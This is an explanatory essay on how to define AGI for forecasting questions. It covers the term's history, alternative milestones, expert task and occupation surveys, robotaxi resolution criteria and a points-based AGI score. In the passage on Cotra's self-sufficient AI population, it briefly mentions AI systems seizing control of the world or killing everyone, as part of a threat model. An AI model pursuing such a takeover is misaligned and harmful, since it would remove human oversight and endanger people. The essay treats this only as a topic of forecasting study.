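# Defining general intelligence for AI timeline questions, and whether a collection of specialist systems counts

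## Why "general intelligence" is hard to forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and level of human mental ability. It has no agreed exact definition, though several companies have said they intend to build it. People who study the future of AI often publish AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability or effect. Many of these forecast when AGI will arrive.

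Suppose two forecasters are asked when AGI will arrive. Rosa says 2028 and Tomas says 2060. Both expect that by about 2028 software will handle almost any job a person does at a computer, roughly as well as a competent professional. Both also expect that robots able to nurse a patient or rewire an old house will take until about 2060. Rosa counts the first development as AGI and Tomas counts only the second, so they differ only in how they define the term. Two people who both answer 2035, on the other hand, may expect very different things, and their disagreement is harder to spot.

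Agreeing on a definition doesn't resolve every disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two descriptions of machines that outdo people at everything were 69 years apart. But the review also found that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. So a better definition won't make Rosa and Tomas's real counterparts agree, but it would let them find out what they disagree about.

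### Questions, criteria and medians

A forecasting question concerns a future event and is written so that people can answer with probabilities or dates and be scored later. Its resolution criteria are the conditions that determine whether and when the event has happened. For example, "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" becomes a forecasting question once someone specifies the weather station, the minimum rainfall in millimeters, and the hours that count.

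Without such criteria, the scores mean very little. Suppose Rosa had put 60% on AGI by the end of 2028, and Tomas 5%. A common scoring method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose also that software masters computer work in 2028, as both expected. If a judge rules that this is AGI, Rosa scores 0.16 and Tomas 0.90. If the judge rules that it isn't, Rosa scores 0.36 and Tomas 0.0025. Both predicted the same events, so which of them scores better depends on whether the judge counts those events as AGI.

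The public mostly sees timelines as a single year, usually the median, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The median alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model of AI progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, group member Eli Lifland put the median for the full automation of coding at an AI company in mid-2032. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would happen by mid-2027, only a year and a half away at the time, and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or longer.

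A median is also different from a modal year, which is the year the forecaster thinks most likely. The group's best-known work, a scenario called *AI 2027*, is named after the modal year of its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo. His median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that day, but many readers still took 2027 for the group's firm prediction. When The Guardian and other newspapers later covered the group's newer estimates, the group complained of substantial errors. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the modal years and the medians separately.

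### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems could replace people in tasks like running a mine or planning a battle, and they did not have to be conscious. This definition was precise enough for an argument about arms races, because that argument depended only on whether an army still needed people.

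Hardly anyone picked the term up. It came into use independently around 2002, when the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls two objections to the main rival, "strong AI". Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed an insulting name for a chess program like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General" had a better opposite, "narrow", the word for systems that each did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam.

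Goertzel then used the term to bring researchers together. Goertzel helped organize a workshop in Bethesda in 2006 and a yearly conference series from 2008, and found that many researchers had been hiding their interest in the subject for fear of their reputations. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the plan was to keep the goal separate from any particular approach, so that logicians, brain modelers and mathematicians could all take part. A loose term helped with that. Goertzel also pointed out in 2011 that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, because every real system is better at some problems than at others. This imprecision is harmless in a conference name, but it makes it harder to decide whether a particular machine qualifies.

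### Harmless at a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2026 essay that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single one at its center. She notes that other useful concepts, such as love and justice, are also like this. When every AI system was narrow, all definitions of AGI were far from being met, so people could understand the term without agreeing on one. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so different listeners take the term to mean different things.

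"General intelligence" is like "the Bay Area" as a destination for someone driving from Los Angeles. For the first several hours the name is precise enough, because the same road leads to San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. Near the end the routes split, and whether the driver has arrived depends on which city is meant.

People once had reason to hope that AI would meet most definitions of AGI at about the same time. Toner notes that this might have happened if machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person. Instead, AI developed uneven abilities, so a system can far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong post written in response to Toner, adds that people's abilities are uneven too, but we don't notice because we use our own profile as the standard. Abilities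 that go together in a person, such as fluent conversation and quick learning from a few examples, don't always occur together in machines.

Because people define AGI differently, they can make conflicting claims about whether it has arrived and each could be right by their own definition. Toner lists serious claims, made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, that AGI had been achieved, alongside serious claims that it was a decade or more away. In September, OpenAI also suggested that AGI may have arrived.

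### Three things the word leaves open

Definitions of general intelligence differ in breadth. Some cover every task that people do and others only mental tasks, and either kind may require machines to do most of the tasks or all of them. Getting from most to all may take decades, since the last few tasks on any list are likely to be the ones that machines find hardest.

A system's level of ability is separate from its generality, but people often confuse the two. Musser's September 2026 article in Scientific American, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates them with two examples: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, holds that AGI arrived with those early language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.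 Many others now use "AGI" to mean something closer to superintelligence, AI far smarter than people. Agüera y Arcas and these others may agree about what today's systems can do but require different levels of ability before they call a system AGI.

The remaining gap, which gets much less attention, is whether all the abilities must sit in one system. Of the definitions that Toner collects, those of the AI researchers François Chollet and Demis Hassabis both begin with the singular "a system". OpenAI's charter has "highly autonomous systems", and Gubrud's 1997 wording was also plural. Nothing suggests that the writers meant to take sides by choosing singular or plural. Yet if a hundred specialist systems, each built for one narrow family of tasks, could together do everything a person can, they might satisfy the plural definitions but not the singular ones.

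A reader's comment under *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* shows how much a judgment of ability can depend on the standard used. It asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s. One could also say the Stone Age, since humans already had the brains and lacked only the surroundings, or that humans still can't, because nobody alone in a room with a notepad could produce a working design. The commenter sees all three standards in arguments about AGI. Testing one model without tools or colleagues applies the third standard, which no human has ever met.

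### Forecasting some other event

One response is to drop the term, as Toner recommends. Toner suggests that anyone who expects AI to change the world at some threshold should name that threshold, such as fully automated AI research or AI that adapts to new work as readily as people do. The three replacements that forecasters have used most each remove one kind of vagueness but introduce another.

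Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is useful to governments and charities, which care more about upheaval than about test scores, and it applies regardless of how the AI works internally or how many systems are involved. But "brings about" is ambiguous. Suppose a system from 2027 would transform the economy over fifteen years without further improvement, but its successor from 2029 needs only two years, so the upheaval arrives in 2031. Either system could be called the transformative one, and some forecasters think AI crossed this line some time ago, because existing systems would eventually transform the world. The date also depends on laws, investment and habits, so two people who agree entirely about the technology can still give different dates.

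Economic thresholds are easier to check, but they may not show whether AGI has arrived. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, mentions two that people have used for AGI itself: $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10% a year. Toner worries that AI might transform a great deal without producing startling economic figures. Conversely, a company could reach the profit threshold by selling a merely useful product to a billion people.

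The AI Futures Project uses a much narrower milestone, the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone covers one occupation in one kind of company, which avoids most of the difficulty of deciding how broad an AI's abilities must be. It is relevant because a company that doesn't need people for coding may improve its AI much faster.

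The milestone is still somewhat vague. It depends on whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, a choice no company will ever have to make, so an outsider would have to guess the answer. It also differs from the group's December 2025 definition, in which an automated coder was an AI able to replace the project's entire coding staff. A company might prefer to lose its engineers while they were still doing something the AI couldn't, so the preference could come some time before full replacement.

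Nor does a clear target have to be an easy one. The group first dated the automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that a single setting in that model, for whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. In its second-quarter update for 2026, AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Its favored method now starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The assumption is that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, which gives

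months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, which gives a wait of about 21 months. Raising the target to 32, the figure from the group's full model, adds less than four months, so the exact definition of the milestone matters rather little here. The estimate of present uplift matters far more. With an uplift of 4, the figure from a survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait is 13 months; with 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, it is 44. People who accept the same definition and formula can differ by two and a half years because they disagree about how much AI helps programmers today.

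In the same update, the group admits it had never been clear about whether it was forecasting when milestones would really occur, or when they would occur if everyone went as fast as technically feasible. Its documents implied the first, but some members had been assuming the second. The group has now settled on the second, so a law that slowed AI down would not count against its forecasts.

Ajeya Cotra's alternative, proposed in January 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is to forecast a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Because the definition covers a set of systems, it avoids the question of whether one system must do everything. It also requires no comparison with human experts, because the test is whether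 the systems could keep running without people. Cotra studies whether AI could seize control of the world, and the milestone bears directly on that question, because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would stop running too.

It also brings out disagreements that "AGI" conceals. Cotra thinks such a population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and expects many people who say we already have AGI to find this absolutely crazy. The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, since people might still run the power plants after capable systems exist. Cotra counts this as an advantage, expecting chipmakers and AI companies to race to automate as soon as they can and considering any disagreement about that worth discovering. As with the automated coder, the weakness is that nobody can run the test. Cotra expects a murky period when people still do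 odd jobs throughout the supply chain and no one can tell how replaceable they are. The event probably also comes much too late for someone concerned with wages or schooling.

A new question usually works better with one of these targets, or something equally specific, than with "AGI" alone. But the term is hard to drop altogether, because decades of older forecasts use it and anyone who wants to know whether opinion has shifted needs something comparable. AI Futures Project avoids the word in most of its modeling, but its charts of how its views have changed since 2021 still use "AGI", defined there as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Virtually all" is the sort of phrase Cotra complains about, because readers interpret it in such different ways.

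### What a question writer has to decide

Whichever term a forecasting question uses, its writer has to make the same decisions. They are easiest to make in this order, because each one narrows the options for the next.

1. What is the forecast for? A person preparing for mass unemployment and a person worried about losing control of AI need different events, and may not need AGI at all.
2. What has to be covered? The writer can list tasks and occupations or list mental abilities, and must say whether physical work is included and whether "most" will do.
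3. How good is good enough? This means naming the people for comparison, whether typical adults, working professionals or the best in the field, and saying how reliable and how cheap the AI has to be.
4. Does the event occur when AI could do the work, or when it is in fact doing it? The writer should add whether forecasters are to allow for wars, laws and deliberate slowdowns, and whether they should answer with a year or with a probability.
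5. Must one system do everything? If several may share the work, the criteria have to cover who or what assigns it, and how much additional software and human help is permissible.
6. Who rules on the result, from what evidence, and by when? An event that no outsider can observe needs a stand-in that outsiders can check, along with a rule for the case where the evidence is mixed.

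## Breaking general intelligence into tasks and occupations

Rosa and Tomas, the forecasters who turned out to mean different things by AGI, could find most of their disagreement in an afternoon by going through a list of tasks and predicting when AI will be able to do each one. They could ask when it will fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant, drive a truck, or wire a new house. These questions don't require a theory of intelligence, because people can watch a machine succeed or fail at each task. Researchers have used such lists for about a decade, partly to get forecasts they can score later. They also use them as a stand-in for general intelligence, reasoning that AI able to do everything on a long enough list would have to be general.

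Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* describes three ways people have predicted automation: analyzing which features of a task make it easy or hard for AI, matching task descriptions to AI patents, and asking experts when they expect AI to automate a task. Asking experts is the most direct, but their answers depend heavily on how carefully the task is described.

### Thirty-nine tasks and the meaning of "feasible"

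The AI Impacts survey of October 2023, the largest of its kind, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. The survey covered 39 tasks, but each respondent saw only four, so each task drew around 250 estimates.

Most of the tasks come from AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016), which the research group used in its first survey. Many entries define success. A robot has to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A telephone banking system has to match human operators without annoying customers more than they do. The seven tasks added in 2023 all require the machine to work without further human input once it has its instructions.

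A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so business plans don't affect the forecast. For example, laundry counts as feasible if such a lab could build a laundry robot in less than a year, even if it prefers to build chatbots.

Each respondent gave three pairs of probabilities and years, such as 10% by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2060. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of three points and then averaged the curves. They counted the few answers of "never" as 100 million years. The headline date for a task is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, so it combines the answers of people who disagree a great deal.

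By this measure, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for some purpose) were both expected to reach an even chance by 2028. The 2024 preprint of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists how long the six slowest tasks were expected to take to reach that point: 12 years, or 2035, for replicating a machine-learning paper and for working out the physical laws of a virtual world; 17 years for wiring a new home; 19 for writing a good machine-learning paper; 22 for proving publishable theorems; and 27, or 2050, for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

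Mathematics went much faster than that. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. If the solution counts, it came 24 years before the survey's date, but the task requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A judge would have to decide whether a borrowed idea counts as human input.

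The Riemann hypothesis is even more famous but is a weaker case under this wording. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found by the company's AI, Claude. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end. A strict judge could therefore accept the Navier–Stokes result but not this one.

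The task about publishable theorems is even stricter in one respect, because it requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and autonomously, "including generating the theorems to prove". People had posed both famous problems long before, so neither proof would satisfy this requirement. Respondents still expected AI to achieve this task five years sooner.

Physical tasks have moved more slowly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 review of the field, the roboticist and entrepreneur Rodney Brooks reports no lab demonstration of a robot that can get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter. A new house is emptier than a lived-in one, but a robot electrician would still need to climb, reach into walls and handle flexible cable. No robot has yet done the wiring task ahead of the survey's date of 2040.

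In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked the survey's 32 tasks and judged that AI had achieved 10 of them; the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.19. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and shuffling the experts' dates among the tasks gave 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing.

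Levermore also had trouble judging which tasks were "feasible". A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the absence of one proves little, because a lab may have succeeded privately or never tried. Levermore therefore gave labs an extra year, comparing public successes as of February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with what the experts had expected after five and a half years. This method probably undercounts the feasible tasks, and deciding whether a task had been met was still partly subjective. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks met was 7 to 15.

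### Whole occupations

Occupations are closer than tasks to what most people care about. Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated when machines could do the work of four occupations better and more cheaply than humans: retail salesperson, truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. They expected machines to reach that point in the order listed, at around 2035 for truck driver and after 2050 for both surgeon and AI researcher. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics, their own field.

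The survey respondents' answers about AI research are hard to reconcile. They expected AI to be able to run a study and write it up for a leading conference by 2042, but they didn't expect it to be able to do the job of an AI researcher until at least eight years later. They may have thought the job includes much more than writing papers, or the two questions may have prompted different guesses. The latter problem also affects the survey's forecasts for all tasks and all occupations.

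Another kind of survey asks people to sort occupations without giving dates. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk of automation within two decades. Their estimate depended on the judgments of a small workshop of economists and machine-learning researchers, who labeled 37 of 70 occupations as at risk and the rest as not at risk. Frey and Osborne then trained a program on those labels to classify 702 occupations.

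Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked much larger groups about the same 70 occupations. The 101 robotics experts marked an average of 29.0 occupations as at risk, compared with 31.1 for the 200 AI experts and 36.5 for the 473 non-experts. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two groups of experts, but not the gap between experts and non-experts. People who marked fewer occupations also tended to predict later dates for machines that can do most professions.

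The non-experts' median was 37, the same as the workshop's figure. Walsh concludes that the public expects automation sooner than experts do. But the non-experts were readers of an online article that reported a poker program's victory over top players, then discussed Frey and Osborne's work, and then invited them to take the survey. Reading the article may partly explain their bolder predictions.

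These counts also don't show which occupations each person chose, so two people who each mark 30 may have marked different ones. "At risk" doesn't specify how much of the job a machine must do, how well, or whether employers have to buy it, so people could still disagree about who was right in 2037, when Walsh's two decades end.

### Twelve experts and a missing cup

The OECD tried to avoid vague job titles by using real examinations. For its *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, 12 computer scientists rated whether AI could carry out 13 practical tasks from German and American tests that certify workers in six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. They did this in July 2022, before ChatGPT, so the ratings are out of date, but their disagreements are still useful.

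Each expert chose a confidence of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the OECD counted the two lowest as no and the two highest as yes. At least seven of the twelve experts agreed that AI could do four of the tasks, and at least seven agreed that it couldn't do five others. They split on the remaining four: giving a manicure, a metalwork task, an office administration task, and making a 3D model with design software.

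Experts could split on the 3D modeling task because its description didn't say what the object was, so one could picture a cup and another a car. Brief descriptions may also make work look easy. The experts gave the briefly described manicure 35% on average and the fully described permanent wave only 19%, but the manicure may in fact be easier, since it needs less dexterity and involves no chemicals near the head.

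The experts also had different machines in mind. Some imagined a general-purpose system that had never seen the work before, and others imagined one built for the task, which might do it well but cost more than the worker it replaced. The setting mattered too, because a robot that works well in a factory may fail in a salon. Several experts worried that errors would add up over a long task. If a robot gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it will do only about 60% of its jobs correctly (0.95 to the tenth power). An expert who considers the steps separately will therefore be more optimistic than one who considers the finished product.

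In September 2022 the OECD tried again, with videos of the work and separate ratings for underlying capabilities such as mobility and language. The experts liked the aim but found the categories vague and the scale confusing, and many answered "don't know".

### Driving a taxi

Someone writing a forecasting question about when AI will be able to drive a taxi has to specify at least six conditions, each of which can be easy or hard to meet.

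| Condition | Lenient wording | Strict wording |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A mapped area in one large city | Any road a local taxi driver would use, including freeways |
| Weather | The service may stop in bad weather | It runs whenever human taxi drivers are working |
| Remote human help | Staff may answer the car's questions and redirect it, but not steer | None during a ride |
| Safety driver | Nobody in the front seats | Nobody in the front seats or in a car following behind |
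| Accident rate | No more injury crashes per mile than average drivers in the city | No more than professional drivers on the same roads at the same hours |
| Cost | The public buys rides at the posted fare | Fares cover everything, including remote staff and empty trips |

By the lenient wording, AI can drive a taxi. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had service in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride through its app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's own published comparisons have shown that its cars have fewer injury crashes per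 mile than human drivers.

Other services fail even some of the lenient conditions. As of mid-2026, Brooks found that Tesla's robotaxis all had human drivers in them or following right behind. Amazon's Zoox covered a much smaller area and was still not really open to the public.

The answer for Waymo also differs under the strict wording. Brooks describes three groups of people who help its cars. Customer agents take calls from riders. Remote staff can send a car commands, such as to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers earn around $20 for going out to a stuck car, sometimes only to close a door a passenger left open.

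A power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed more clearly how much the cars depend on remote help. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that replies ran late and stationary cars blocked intersections. Waymo called the checks a precaution left over from its early days and said it was refining them. Brooks inferred that the company had too few people on duty.

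Instead of banning human help, a question writer could limit it to, say, one request per thousand miles. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention is the key figure for the whole industry because it determines whether the companies can make money. But a limit is only useful if the companies publish the rate, and Brooks complains that they don't disclose the human involvement.

Place and cost also look harder in the strict column. Waymo pulled back from freeway driving in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Such a change also affects the accident rate, because the company no longer drives the same mix of miles as the people it is compared with. Service areas also keep changing. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion within a single week in October, so a question about "San Diego" needs a boundary and a date. Most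 of the cities in these announcements rarely get snow, with Denver the main exception. Hubbard finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and those miles still cost money.

Whether a prediction comes true can depend on one of these conditions, as Brooks's own predictions show. On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. One was that driverless taxi services would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. "Driverless" then meant that the car had no driver on board and nobody sending it control inputs from elsewhere. In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed the rule to count services with remote operators, but still excluded any with a safety driver in a front seat.

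Brooks then ruled the prediction correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo might double from five cities to ten in 2026 but could not grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo had already passed ten cities by September, so it now needs to grow about three and a half times to reach 50. The ruling still looks likely to hold, but San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland are all among the 100 biggest cities, and a judge would have to decide whether service across the Bay Area counts as one city or several. The original entry also described cars that people would drive at other times. Brooks did not mention this detail in the ruling, and it has nothing to do with how well the cars drive themselves.

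The relaxed rule could reverse the result for another prediction. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi in a major American city would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary locations before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo did this years before 2032 if remote help is allowed and its choice of stopping places is free enough, but it still hasn't happened if "driverless" keeps its 2018 meaning.

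The phrase "no earlier than" also makes these predictions easier to get right. Brooks would be correct about the 50 cities if the event came in 2028, in 2060 or never. Someone who wants to know when to expect driverless taxis also needs a date by which they will probably have arrived, or a probability for each year.

### Designing a building

A judge can count taxi rides because they are short and numerous. Building design is harder to judge this way because buildings are mostly one-offs, and "design" can mean anything from an attractive picture to drawings a contractor can build from. For example, a question about whether AI can design a two-story public library on a sloping corner lot might use the following conditions.

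The machine gets the brief an architect would get, a few pages on what the library is for, how many people will use it and how much the town can spend. Real briefs often include more than the budget allows, so the machine should have to notice this and raise it with the client. It also gets a land survey and a soil report. It may ask for more photographs or measurements, but whoever takes them isn't allowed to offer advice.

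It has to produce structural calculations showing that the foundations, beams and floors will carry their loads, which are unusually heavy in a library because of the books. The design also has to satisfy the local building code on matters such as exits, stairs and wheelchair access. The question writer can rely on the town's building department for this, since it already checks designs against the code and has no stake in the forecast. A permit doesn't show that the library would be pleasant to use, so the client could also compare the design with one from an ordinary firm, without knowing which is which.

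The client then changes the plan twice. Moving the children's room upstairs affects the exits, the elevator, the toilets and the weight on the upper floor, and all the drawings still have to agree afterwards. A system that makes a good first design but can't revise it consistently would fail here, and most real projects that relied on it would fail too.

Finally, many places require a licensed architect or engineer to sign the drawings, and no machine holds a license. For whole occupations, the AI Impacts survey's instructions exclude anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member. A writer could exclude the license in the same way. But the signer also checks the work, and an engineer who spends three weeks correcting the calculations has done part of the design. A fair rule would let the signer approve or reject the drawings, with reasons, but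 not correct them.

Software can already do parts of this. For decades, engineers have used programs to calculate loads and stresses. Autodesk's Forma estimates sunlight, wind and noise around a rough building shape on a real site, and TestFit arranges apartments and parking on a plot to suit a developer's requirements. Language models can search a building code or draft a reply to a client. These tools handle several of the conditions separately, and an architect usually decides what to pass from one tool to the next.

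Combining the parts is harder. The OECD's experts ranked synthesizing knowledge into a product design among the hardest reasoning tasks for AI, though they were judging the systems of 2022. The Remote Labor Index, a newer test that gives AI agents real freelance projects, includes architectural work, but it doesn't require the drawings to qualify for a building permit. Under the wording above, a judge should rule that the event hasn't happened until a building department approves an AI's drawings without anyone having corrected them. One library wouldn't be enough, since a system that can design a library might fail at a hospital. Twenty varied projects would be a more convincing test.

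### What a completed list would show

A list of tasks can leave out much of a job. A sensible list of a taxi driver's duties would not include closing a door that a passenger left open, because any driver would do it without thinking, yet Waymo has to pay someone to do it. The OECD's experts noticed something similar in nursing and cosmetology, where dealing with patients and clients is part of the work. Workers also decide which task to do next and notice when the usual task is the wrong one. Adding items to the list helps, but people tend to discover the missing ones only after a machine has failed at them. A better test would be to have the machine do the actual job for a month, including whatever comes up, though this would be slower and more expensive.

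Machines can also complete a task by narrow means. Libratus, the poker program in Walsh's article, beat top human players in 2017 but could do nothing else. AI Impacts tried to prevent this in some of its tasks, but not in the ones on poker and hit songs. One task requires AI to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played, perhaps 50,000. DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million. Another requires AI to assemble Lego without specialized robot hardware.

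Even the protected tasks don't require a system that does one to do any of the others. The survey counts a task as "feasible" if a lab could get AI to do it within a year, so 39 separate systems could complete the whole list. That would show that AI can do many things, but it would leave open whether any one system is general. The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes, since a truck driver can lose work to a system that can only drive trucks.

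A single system that did all 39 tasks would be impressive, but the list is an odd sample of what people do. Eight of the tasks involve games and only four need a robot body. None involves raising a child, managing a team or calming an angry customer face to face. The list has also been public for years, so developers could prepare for it.

A random and secret list would be much better evidence, though still not proof. Suppose someone draws 39 occupations at random from the 702 in Frey and Osborne's study after the developers have finished, and one system does all 39 well. The system could still be incapable of about 50 of the 702. A random draw of 39 would miss all 50 about one time in twenty.

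## Breaking general intelligence into mental abilities

Schools and employers test reading, arithmetic and reasoning because they can't try a school leaver at all 702 occupations in Frey and Osborne's study. They assume that someone who does well on the tests could learn most jobs. Some researchers want to judge AI similarly, by scoring a system on the mental abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. By this definition, general intelligence is the broadest ability because it helps with all such tasks.

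A good ability score would help predict performance even on tasks that nobody thought to list. However, abilities are harder to observe than tasks. A judge can watch a robot fold laundry, but has to infer how good a system's memory is from its answers to test questions, and those answers may depend on something other than memory.

### Ten domains at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies almost all major IQ tests of recent decades. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many kinds of mental tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing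 in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

One standard version has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. If Rosa and Tomas adopted this definition, they could count a system as AGI without waiting for robots that can nurse a patient or rewire a house.

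The definition has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100, and divides each domain's points among narrower abilities. In the on-the-spot reasoning domain, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. One theory-of-mind question is whether a shopper who picks up a can of moldy chips and walks to the cashier is likely to know about the mold. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures adaptation by having people work out a sorting rule when they are told only whether each guess was right.

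The table gives the points that Hendrycks and colleagues awarded to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a test item | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
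| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a set of flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
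| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the definition specifies kinds of tasks and graders use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exact questions, but two careful graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that graders can also choose the weights, the conditions for the memory tests and the rule for combining scores. A forecasting question based on the AGI score would have to specify these choices and name a grader.

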